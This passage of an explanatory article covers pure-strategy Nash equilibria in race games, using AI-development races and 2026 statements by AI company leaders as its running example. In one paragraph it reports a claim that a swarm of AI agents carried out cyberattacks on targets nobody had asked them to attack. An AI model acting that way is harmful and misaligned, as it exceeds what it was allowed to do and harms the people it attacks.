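# Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Race Games and Their Efficiency

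## Games, pure strategies and what makes a game a race

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its models is the race game, in which two sides compete for a prize that goes mainly to whoever finishes first, and each can improve its odds by spending more or taking more risk. Economists built the early versions around 1980 to study firms racing to develop a new technology. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied similar models to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems and worry about how haste may affect safety.

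A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of such a race is a pair of speeds, chosen without randomizing, where each side's speed is best for itself given the other's. The efficiency of that equilibrium is how well the two sides do there compared with the best they could do together.

### The basic terms

In a game, each player chooses from a set of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, in money or whatever else that player cares about.

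Two bakeries, North and South, are on the same street. Each can open at five or seven in the morning. The street's commuters are worth a total of 12 a week, in hundreds of euros. If both bakeries open at the same hour, each gets 6. If only one opens at five, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Opening at five also costs a bakery 2 in extra wages. Each cell below lists North's payoff first.

| | South opens at seven | South opens at five |
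|---|---|---|
| North opens at seven | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| North opens at five | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If South opens at seven, North gets 6 by opening at seven and 8 by opening at five. Opening at five is therefore North's *best response*, the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. If South opens at five, North gets 2 by opening at seven and 4 by opening at five, so five is again its best response. A strategy that is a best response to everything the other player could do is a *dominant strategy*. Opening at five is dominant for North and, since the two bakeries are in the same position, for South as well.

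A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Let u₁(s₁, s₂) be player 1's payoff when player 1 uses strategy s₁ and player 2 uses s₂. The pair (s₁\*, s₂\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every strategy s₁ of player 1, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles swapped. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot used the idea in 1838 for firms choosing how much to produce, and the mathematician John Nash gave the general definition around 1950.

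The table is small enough to check every cell, and the only equilibrium is for both bakeries to open at five. If both open at seven, either bakery gains by switching alone (6 becomes 8). If one opens at five and the other at seven, the later one gains by switching (2 becomes 4). If both open at five, a bakery that switches alone drops from 4 to 2.

It is also a poor result for both of them. The *joint payoff*, the sum of the two players' payoffs, is 8 when both open at five and 12 when both open at seven. A switch by both players from five to seven would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A change can raise the joint payoff without being a Pareto improvement. If South alone went back to seven, the joint payoff would rise from 8 to 10, but South's own payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and South would refuse unless North paid it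 something.

Both measures include only the two players' payoffs, so "efficient" here means efficient for those two players. The commuters may like having bread at five, and the people who live above the shops may hate the noise, but the table includes neither effect.

### The parts of a race

The bakeries are already running a small race. Its general form has five parts:

- a prize A for the side that finishes first;
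- a smaller payoff B for the side that finishes second, which may be zero or even negative;
- odds of winning that depend on what both sides do (write p for one side's chance of coming first);
- a private cost c, which each side pays for its own speed;
- sometimes, a risk that falls on both sides whichever of them caused it (write d for the expected loss).

One side's expected payoff is then

p·A + (1 − p)·B − c − d.

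In the bakery example, A is 10, B is 2, and c is 2 for a bakery that opens at five. If both bakeries open at the same hour, each has p = ½, which gives ½·10 + ½·2 = 6 before wages, as in the table. The example does not yet include d.

The same formula is more useful in the form B + p·(A − B) − c − d, because a side's gain from going faster depends on A − B, the difference between first and second place. If second place is nearly as good as first, neither side has much reason to hurry, however valuable the technology is.

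The shared risk can change the game's equilibria. Suppose that a delivery van before dawn annoys the neighbours so much that they boycott both bakeries, even if only one opened early, and each bakery loses 3. If both open at seven, they still get 6 each. If only one opens at five, it now gets 5 instead of 8, and the other gets −1. If both open at five, each gets 1. Opening at five is no longer dominant, because a bakery whose rival opens at seven does better by also opening at seven (6 rather than 5). If the rival opens at five, opening at five is still better (1 rather than −1). The game now has two pure equilibria, one with both bakeries opening at seven and one with both opening at five, and which one occurs depends on what each owner expects the other to do.

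Not all published models have every part. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note that in older models of research races no disaster could strike both sides. Their own model of two AI firms includes this shared risk, but it has no direct cost of speed and no finishing line. Each firm's profit at any moment is e^(αa − βb), where a is its own capability, b is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A lead therefore raises a firm's profit continuously, and both firms earn more if they advance equally. The only deterrent to speed is the chance of a disaster that ends all profits for both. That chance depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

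That paper assumes that in a disaster the firms lose only their own future profits, which affects any conclusion about efficiency. Fudenberg and Koh remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took some of society's losses into account. The joint payoff of two AI companies, like the bakeries', is the sum of the two players' payoffs and doesn't measure what is good for the public.

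In the simplest races, each player chooses between only two speeds. A 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a race in which two countries each choose between Baseline and Accelerated development of AI. The following sections use this race as their running example.

### Definite choices and random ones

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice, or a rule that gives a definite choice in every situation. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among pure strategies with set probabilities, such as opening at five if a die comes up one or two and at seven otherwise.

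Pure strategies fit races well because the choices in a race are mostly large commitments. A company that starts a big training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) ties up an enormous number of chips for weeks or months. A national programme needs a budget, sites and staff. Nobody sensible decides such things by rolling a die, and it would be hard to say what the die was for. Randomising helps a player who must stay unpredictable, like a footballer taking a penalty, since a goalkeeper who knows the direction of the shot will probably save it. Speed in a race often works just as well when the rival sees it coming. (There are exceptions. If whoever outspends the other by a cent takes the whole prize, then being predictable is fatal.)

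In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pure strategy is a rule that assigns a speed, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed), to every date and every public history up to that date. Under one rule that Fudenberg and Koh examine, roughly, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The same rule has a firm that is ahead run to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pause until either safety or its rival has caught up. If the two firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance exactly as fast as safety does. A firm following this rule might change speed many times, but it would still be playing a pure strategy because the rule leaves nothing to chance.

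Mixed strategies still matter, because some games have no pure equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium once mixing is allowed. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper on AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm use a private source of randomness to choose when to stop developing for good. They find that when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each firm may want to be the one that stops second.

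Mixed strategies can also be interpreted without assuming that players randomize. In the bakery game with the boycott, there is a mixed equilibrium besides the two pure ones, in which each bakery opens at seven with probability ⅔. Against a rival that does this, opening at seven brings ⅔·6 − ⅓·1 = 3⅔ on average, and opening at five brings ⅔·5 + ⅓·1 = 3⅔, so neither choice is better. But the same probabilities can arise if South's owner knows when South will open, for private reasons such as how early the staff can arrive or how much the owner dislikes getting up early. North doesn't know those reasons, so from its point of view South has a ⅔ chance of opening at seven. The economist John Harsanyi made this precise in 1973 by showing that, in almost all games, a mixed equilibrium is very close to a pure equilibrium of a slightly different game in which each player has a little private information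 about its own payoffs.

The ⅔ can be read as a threshold for North's belief about South. North does better to open at seven if it thinks the chance that South will open at seven is above ⅔, and at five if it thinks the chance is lower. A government deciding whether to speed up its AI programme, without knowing what the other government has decided, faces the same kind of calculation.

### What AI company leaders said in 2026

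Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described the AI race in nearly these terms when they shared a stage at the annual Davos meeting in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" so that society could get the transition right, and added that this would require coordination. Amodei, who expected very powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, wished the longer timeline were right. The moderator pointed out that they could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

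Hassabis went further in a separate panel. Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* that when Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so".

Amodei also argued on stage that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis rather than between two countries. He was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Whether or not he is right about the chips, he was describing two games with different players. Two companies under one legal system can sign contracts and let a regulator check on them, while two rival states have far fewer ways to make and enforce an agreement.

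By July, employees had joined executives in voicing the worry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. *Pacing*, in his sense, means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. (Fudenberg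 and Koh's formal version is stricter, with capabilities advancing exactly as fast as safety.) Amodei's plan has three steps: each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally; companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

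The Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

There are reasons to discount all this. Public statements are easy to make, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain). *AI rivals found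 rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) notes that nothing physically prevents a company from slowing down, but lists several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. In the formula, a side with a lead can give up some speed before its p falls very far, and how much depends on the size of the lead.

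Even taken at face value, the statements fix only part of the payoff table. Someone who would slow down if everyone did ranks "both slow" above "both fast". The bakeries rank those outcomes the same way with the boycott (6 against 1) and without it (6 against 4), but opening early is dominant without the boycott, and both opening late is an equilibrium with it. The two cases differ in whether a player who is sure that its rival has slowed down would still rather go fast. Hassabis's answer in Davos doesn't settle this, because he was asked about a pause that included his own company. Hashim called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast would be dominant. Fudenberg and Koh, who open *Racing to Ruin* with the Davos remarks, think it depends on the size of the danger. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does.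 When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

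## How to find the pure equilibria of a race with two choices

The open textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a method for finding the pure equilibria of a small game by hand. You underline the row player's highest payoff in each column of the payoff table and the column player's highest payoff in each row. If two payoffs tie for highest, you underline both. Each underlined payoff marks a best response to the other player's choice, so the pure Nash equilibria are exactly the cells with both payoffs underlined.

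To try this on a table with more than four cells, suppose the two bakeries (without the boycott) can also open at three in the morning. The first to open still takes 10 of the 12, but staff for that hour cost 7 instead of 2. Bold type replaces the underlining.

| | South opens at seven | South opens at five | South opens at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| North opens at seven | 6, 6 | 2, **8** | **2**, 3 |
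| North opens at five | **8**, 2 | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| North opens at three | 3, **2** | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |

If South opens at three, North does best to open at seven, so five is no longer a dominant strategy. But only the middle cell has two marks, so both bakeries opening at five is still the only pure equilibrium.

### Deleting dominated strategies

Sometimes there is a shortcut. Opening at three gives North less than opening at five whatever South does (3 instead of 8, 3 instead of 4, and −1 instead of 0), so five *strictly dominates* three. A sensible North will never open at three, and neither will South, so we can delete the last row and the last column. This leaves the original two-by-two table, where five strictly dominates seven. Deleting seven for both bakeries leaves only the cell where both open at five.

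*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) shows that, in any finite game, crossing out strictly dominated strategies never removes an equilibrium or creates a false one, and that the order of deletion does not affect the result. If a single cell survives, it is the game's only equilibrium.

Each round requires assuming a little more about the players. The first requires only that each owner prefers more money to less. The second also requires North to be confident that South has ruled out three, because seven is North's better choice if South opens at three.

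The dominance also has to be strict. One strategy *weakly* dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one, and deleting weakly dominated strategies can remove equilibria. In an example of Apt's, two players each show a coin as heads, tails or edge. If either shows edge, both lose 1. Otherwise the first player wins 1 from the second if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. The only pure equilibrium is for both to show edge, where a player who switches alone still loses 1. Heads weakly dominates edge for both players, but deleting edge leaves a game with no pure equilibrium.

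### Why pure equilibria are easier to compute than mixed ones

A computer can mark the cells quickly. If each side can choose among 1,000 speeds, the table has a million cells, and a program can go through them once to find the highest payoffs and a second time to find the cells marked for both sides. The Gambit Project distributes free software that finds these equilibria.

This method requires the whole table. With fifty players and two choices each, the table would have about a quadrillion cells, so people describe such games more compactly, for instance by stating whose choices affect whom. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a game described this way has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe the problem has no fast general method. It remains NP-complete even if each player's payoff depends on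 only a few others. Two-player races avoid this problem because their tables are small enough to write out in full.

Mixed equilibria are hard to find even with two players and the full payoff table. All the strategies a player mixes must have the same expected payoff, or the player would drop the worse ones. Once we know which strategies each player uses, we can find the probabilities by solving simple equations. But if each player has 20 speeds, each could be using any of about a million combinations, which makes about a trillion pairs to try. Some methods avoid trying every pair, but none is known to be fast on every game.

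There is good reason to doubt that a fast method for finding mixed equilibria exists. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the problem *PPAD-complete* for four players, and Chen and Deng then proved the same for two. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same underlying reason that every finite game has an equilibrium. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem as about as close to NP-complete as it could be, given that an equilibrium always exists.

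Settling for an approximate answer helps only so much. Scale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The best fast method for two players, from Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, guarantees a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by switching. That is nearly a third of the whole range. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that with enough players no fixed guarantee better than the trivial one is achievable quickly, if a standard assumption about PPAD holds. (Such assumptions are open to challenge. As the paper notes, recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude claim to refute a related one, the exponential time hypothesis, but their results do not directly contradict the PPAD version.)

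In a race with two choices, none of this is a practical obstacle, since the mixed equilibrium comes from one equation per player.

### The RAND race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries, with the United States and China in mind. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could stand in for human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Each country picks Baseline or Accelerated, where Accelerated is faster because it puts less into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. Four numbers describe the rest:

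- A is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country on Baseline wins against one that accelerates. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability one half.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if at least one of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and conflict between great powers.

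In the RAND race, c is the shared loss, like the bakeries' boycott, which was d in the general formula for a race. In that formula c was a private cost of speed, which the RAND race doesn't have.

If both countries choose Baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. Call this M. A country that accelerates alone wins with probability 1 − x, so its expected prize is (1 − x)A + xB. Subtracting M leaves

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

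the *speed gain*: what a country gains in expected prize by being the only one to accelerate, before any risk cost. The country left on Baseline expects xA + (1 − x)B, which is M − k. One side's gain is the other's loss, because speed changes who wins the prize but adds nothing to it. If both accelerate, the odds are even again and each expects M, less the shared cost. That fills the table.

| | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
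|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | M, M | M − k − c, M + k − c |
| Country 1: Accelerated | M + k − c, M − k − c | M − c, M − c |

To mark it, a country has to make two comparisons.

Suppose first that the rival accelerates. Accelerating then yields M − c and Baseline yields M − k − c, so accelerating is better by k. The shared cost c cancels because the rival's acceleration imposes it on the country either way. The difference k is positive as long as first place is worth more than second and speed improves the odds of finishing first. It is therefore an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, however large the danger is.

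If the rival stays on Baseline, a country's payoff is M + k − c if it accelerates and M if it doesn't, a difference of k − c. Accelerating brings on the shared cost in this case, so the country gains only if k is larger than c.

So if k exceeds c, Accelerated is dominant and mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium. If k is less than c, it is also an equilibrium for both players to stay on Baseline.

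### Two numerical versions

Abraham and colleagues leave the letters open. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Then M is 60 and k is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With a shared cost of 10, the marked table looks like this:

| c = 10 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | 60, 60 | 34, **66** |
| Country 1: Accelerated | **66**, 34 | **50**, **50** |

Deleting strictly dominated choices gives the same answer. Accelerated strictly dominates Baseline (it pays 66 against 60 if the other country chooses Baseline, and 50 against 34 if the other chooses Accelerated), so we delete Baseline for both countries, and only the cell where both choose Accelerated remains. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each country gets 50 there but would get 60 if both chose Baseline.

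Raise the shared cost to 25 and change nothing else:

| c = 25 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | **60**, **60** | 19, 51 |
| Country 1: Accelerated | 51, 19 | **35**, **35** |

Now neither strategy dominates the other, so deletion removes nothing. The marks show two equilibria, one with both countries on Baseline and one with both accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Each country wants to match the other, and both do better if they match on Baseline. The table alone does not determine which equilibrium they will play.

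The changeover comes at c = 16, where the problem in Apt's coin game reappears. A player who accelerates alone gets 60, the same as from staying on Baseline, so both payoffs get a mark and mutual Baseline is still an equilibrium. But Accelerated weakly dominates Baseline, and deleting Baseline for that reason would remove the better equilibrium.

Even if the danger c stays at 10, the game becomes a coordination game if B rises above 50, because a country that comes second then has less to lose. The same happens if x rises above 0.375, so that a lone accelerator wins less than 62.5% of the time instead of 70%.

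### The forms RAND sets aside

The two comparisons can come out four ways in principle. The RAND race, as defined, uses only the top row of this table.

| Equilibria | k above c | k below c |
|---|---|---|
| k positive | both accelerate | both accelerate, or both stay on Baseline |
| k negative | exactly one accelerates | both stay on Baseline |

The form in which exactly one side accelerates is called *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, uses chicken to represent brinkmanship. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but write that it could arise if x is above one half and either B exceeds A or c is negative.

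The paper's own payoff table rules out the combination with B above A. If x is above one half and B exceeds A, both factors of k are negative, so k is positive, and accelerating is the better choice against a rival that accelerates. With A = 20, B = 100 and x = 0.7, for example, k is again 16 and every entry in the payoff table is the same as before. Accelerating now makes a country more likely to lose the race, which is the outcome it prefers. For the game to be chicken, k must be negative and c must be even more negative. A race in which accelerating does any shared harm can't be chicken in this model.

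Both countries staying on Baseline is the only equilibrium if k is negative and c is positive. Abraham and colleagues associate this case with x above one half, which they call "a reversal of the usual dynamic", and add that it typically requires B to exceed A. Here too, the two reversals would cancel out, because k is negative only when exactly one of them holds.

Either reversal is less far-fetched than the appendix suggests. Elsewhere, the same report calls an advantage for the second mover "both plausible and significant" and mentions that accelerated development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. If such setbacks raised x to 0.55 with the original A and B, k would be −4. Baseline would then be dominant at any positive shared cost, so neither country would need a treaty to stay on it.

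### Relaxing the assumptions

The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a lot. The model assumes that the two countries are identical, that AGI will certainly arrive, and that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

The good equilibrium, in which both countries choose Baseline, can disappear when they estimate the shared cost differently. Suppose country 1 puts the cost at 10 and country 2 puts it at 25, each knows the other's estimate, and k is 16 for both. Accelerated is then dominant for country 1. Country 2 would choose Baseline if country 1 did, but it can rule that out, and it does better to accelerate against an accelerating rival. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to accelerate.

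If AGI were not certain but arrived with some fixed probability whatever the countries did, and they got nothing otherwise, every payoff would shrink in proportion, so the marks and the equilibria would stay the same. The equilibria can change only if a country's choice affects whether AGI arrives.

The fixed shared cost matters a great deal. Write c₁ for the cost if one country accelerates and c₂ for the cost if both do. Against a rival on Baseline, accelerating still pays if k exceeds c₁. Against a rival that accelerates, the cost no longer drops out, because joining in raises it from c₁ to c₂. Accelerating then pays only if k exceeds c₂ − c₁. With k = 16 as before:

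| c₁ | c₂ | Both on Baseline | Accelerator and rival, if only one accelerates | Both accelerate | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 each | 66 and 34 | 50 each | both accelerate |
| 10 | 20 | 60 each | 66 and 34 | 40 each | both accelerate |
| 10 | 30 | 60 each | 66 and 34 | 30 each | exactly one accelerates (two equilibria) |
| 25 | 25 | 60 each | 51 and 19 | 35 each | both accelerate, or both on Baseline |
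| 25 | 40 | 60 each | 51 and 19 | 20 each | both accelerate, or both on Baseline |
| 25 | 50 | 60 each | 51 and 19 | 10 each | both on Baseline |

If first place is still worth more than second, speed still improves the odds of winning, and every cost is positive, the race can be either Chicken or the Baseline-only game. Mutual acceleration is therefore no longer an equilibrium in every version of the race.

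Even if only the winner's AGI can do harm, there is a reason to let the cost rise with the number of countries that accelerate. In the RAND table, both countries bear the cost c whenever at least one accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Suppose they bear it only if the winner accelerated. A lone accelerator wins 70% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.7c if one country accelerates and c if both do. Mutual acceleration is then the only equilibrium when c is below about 23. Between about 23 and 53, mutual acceleration and mutual Baseline are both equilibria. Above 53, only mutual Baseline is, because a country whose rival accelerates does better to hold back, with a 30% chance of winning safely, than to accelerate too, with even odds of winning but a certain cost of c.

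*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that only the winner's AI matters. But in its model, a side that builds alone is sure to win, so holding back while a rival builds does not reduce the danger. Both sides building therefore remains an equilibrium unless disaster is certain. In a comment, its author adds that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause disaster, both sides pausing could become the only equilibrium over an upper range of probabilities.

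In the simplest version of that idea, each hasty project adds the same amount of danger, whoever wins, so c₂ is twice c₁. Both comparisons are then between k and c₁, and a coordination game is no longer possible. Each country has a dominant strategy, which is Accelerated if k is larger than c₁ and Baseline if k is smaller.

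## When a pure equilibrium exists and when it is the only one

Every version of the RAND race in the last section has at least one pure equilibrium, but some races have none. Suppose two sailing boats are on the final leg of a race, with one slightly ahead. Each crew must choose the left or right side of the course before seeing where the other goes. If both boats take the same side, they get the same wind, and the leader wins nine times out of ten. If they split, the result depends on which side gets the better wind, and each boat has an even chance. The payoffs below are percentage chances of winning, with best responses in bold.

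| | Trailing boat goes left | Trailing boat goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | **90**, 10 | 50, **50** |
| Leader goes right | 50, **50** | **90**, 10 |

No cell has both payoffs in bold. The leader does better by matching and the trailing boat does better by splitting off, so in every cell one of the crews would do better by switching sides. (Textbooks usually present this game with coins and call it matching pennies.) The only equilibrium is mixed. Each crew picks a side at random with even odds, and the leader wins 70% of the time.

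### How common pure equilibria are

To see how unusual the boats are, we can fill payoff tables with random numbers and count the pure equilibria. Suppose each player can go slow or fast, and every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. The pure equilibria depend only on each player's best responses to slow and to fast, which can follow four patterns: always slow, always fast, match the rival, or do the opposite. All four are equally likely for each player, so there are 16 equally likely combinations. The table shows how many pure equilibria each combination has.

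| | Rival: always slow | Rival: always fast | Rival: match | Rival: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 16 combinations have a pure equilibrium, so the probability of having one is 7/8. The two exceptions are the boats' game and the same game with the roles swapped.

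In a random game where each player has m choices, a cell is player 1's best response with probability 1/m and player 2's with probability 1/m, so it is an equilibrium with probability 1/m². Since there are m² cells, the average number of pure equilibria is exactly one, however large the table, though some games have several and others have none. As m grows, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean one, the usual pattern for counts of rare and nearly independent events. The chance that a game has no pure equilibrium therefore tends to 1/e, about 37%, and the share of games with at least one tends to 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

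Goldberg, Goldman and Newman worked out the exact probability in 1968. If the players have m₁ and m₂ choices, it is the sum, over t from 1 up to the smaller of the two numbers, of

(−1)^(t+1) · C(m₁, t) · C(m₂, t) · t! / (m₁m₂)^t,

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to pick t things out of m. The formula counts the ways to place t equilibria so that no two share a row or a column, which they can't do when there are no ties. It gives 7/8 for two choices each, 79% for three and 67% for ten.

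The same year, Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, proved that the limit is 1 − 1/e for any number of players greater than one. Dresher worked at RAND on a project for the US Air Force, and the preface explains that decision makers don't like to use a mixed strategy because "it means leaving the decision to chance". It concludes that a mixed strategy is rarely optimal when players have many strategies. This overstates the result, since more than a third of large random games have no pure equilibrium.

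Pure equilibria are much rarer in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Dresher also gives the probability that such a game has one, which is m₁! m₂! / (m₁ + m₂ − 1)!. This is two thirds when each player has two choices, 30% when each has three, and about one in 9,200 when each has ten.

The percentages for random tables don't predict much about any particular race, because a race's payoffs aren't random. Neighbouring speeds have similar payoffs, and both sides usually face much the same trade-off. If the shared cost in the RAND race were zero, the two countries' payoffs would always add up to the same total, making their interests as directly opposed as the boats'. The race would still have a pure equilibrium, because going faster would always raise a country's own payoff. To know whether a race has a pure equilibrium, we have to use its structure.

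### Symmetric games

Every symmetric game with two players and two choices each has a pure equilibrium. A game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, with the same choices and the same payoffs from them. Suppose the choices are slow and fast, and neither "both slow" nor "both fast" is an equilibrium. Then fast is the better reply to slow, and slow is the better reply to fast, so one player going fast while the other goes slow is an equilibrium.

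This covers the RAND race for any values of its parameters, including versions where the shared cost grows when both countries accelerate. It doesn't cover the boat race, because the leader and the trailing boat are not interchangeable.

The argument fails with three choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. In a symmetric game both players have the same list of best replies, so a pure equilibrium requires either a choice that is the best reply to itself or two choices that are best replies to each other. A loop of three has neither. Such loops are unusual, however. Only two of the 27 possible lists of best replies to three choices are loops of three, so a random symmetric game with three choices has a pure equilibrium with probability 25/27. As the number of choices grows, this probability falls towards 1 − e^(−1.5),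 or about 78%, according to *The limit distribution of pure strategy Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games*.

### Speeds on a continuous scale

Real competitors can choose from a whole range of speeds. Let each side pick any speed from 0 to 1. A theorem that Sadler, in lecture slides on networks, credits to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan (all of whom published on it in 1952) guarantees a pure equilibrium under these conditions:

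- Each player's set of choices is *compact* and *convex*. For speeds, this means a range that has no gaps and includes both of its endpoints.
- Payoffs are continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's speed changes them only a little.
- Each player's payoff is *quasi-concave* in its own choice. As a player speeds up, with the rival's speed fixed, its payoff climbs to a single peak (which may be flat) and then falls. It never dips and recovers.

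Sadler's slides require the payoff to be *concave*, which is a slightly stronger condition than having a single peak. Each extra unit of speed must add no more to the payoff than the unit before.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that each player has exactly one best speed against each speed of its rival. By continuity, this best speed doesn't jump as the rival's speed changes. Let R₁(y) be player 1's best response to speed y, and R₂(x) player 2's best response to speed x. If player 1 starts at speed x, player 2's best response is R₂(x), and player 1's best response to that is g(x) = R₁(R₂(x)). At x = 0, g(x) can't be less than x, and at x = 1 it can't be more. Since g doesn't jump, g(x) = x for some x from 0 to 1. When player 1 chooses that x and player 2 chooses R₂(x), each is responding optimally to the other.

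On a graph with one player's speed on each axis, a pure equilibrium is a point where the two best-response curves cross. *NE in continuous games*, course notes updated in 2025, recommends drawing the curves and looking for the intersection. For more players, or for best responses that are ranges of speeds, Sakos (2025) gives the full proof in *Lecture 16—Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of the crossing argument.

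Dropping any of the conditions can destroy the equilibrium. If two players each name a number and the larger one wins, no equilibrium exists because the range of choices has no maximum. The boats can choose only left or right, which leaves a gap between their choices, but filling that gap isn't enough to produce an equilibrium. Suppose both boats can take any course from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the trailing boat's payoff is the square of the distance between them, while the leader's is minus that. The leader's best response is to copy the other boat's course. The trailing boat's best response is to go to whichever edge is farther from the leader, so it jumps from 1 to 0 as the leader crosses the middle. The trailing boat's payoff has two peaks, one at each edge, and the two best-response curves never meet.

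The single-peak condition on payoffs is the one most open to doubt in a race. If a small effort is wasted unless it brings a side close to its rival, the payoff first falls as effort rises, then climbs near the rival's level, then falls again. The side then wants either to stay out or to compete hard, and its best response jumps between the two, which is why some contests of effort have no pure equilibrium.

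Nash's theorem about mixed strategies is a special case of the same result. If each boat can choose a probability of going left, the set of choices has no gaps, since a probability can be any number from 0 to 1. A player's average payoff is linear in its own probability, and linear functions count as concave.

### Potential games

Potential games are also guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium, even when the available choices are few and widely spaced. In a *potential game*, there is one function, the same for all players, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in 1996.

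A game with finitely many choices and a potential has a pure equilibrium in any cell where the potential is highest, because no player can raise the potential, and therefore their own payoff, by moving alone. The players can also reach an equilibrium from any starting cell by switching, one at a time, to choices that raise their own payoffs. Each switch raises the potential, so they never return to an earlier cell and must eventually stop.

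The running game has a potential. Set it to 0 when both countries are on Baseline. The first country to accelerate gains k − c, so the potential is k − c when one accelerates. The second then gains k by joining in, which brings the potential to 2k − c. With k = 16, as before:

| | Both on Baseline | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, c = 10 | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| Potential, c = 25 | 0 | −9 | 7 |
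| Joint payoff, c = 10 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint payoff, c = 25 | 120 | 70 | 70 |

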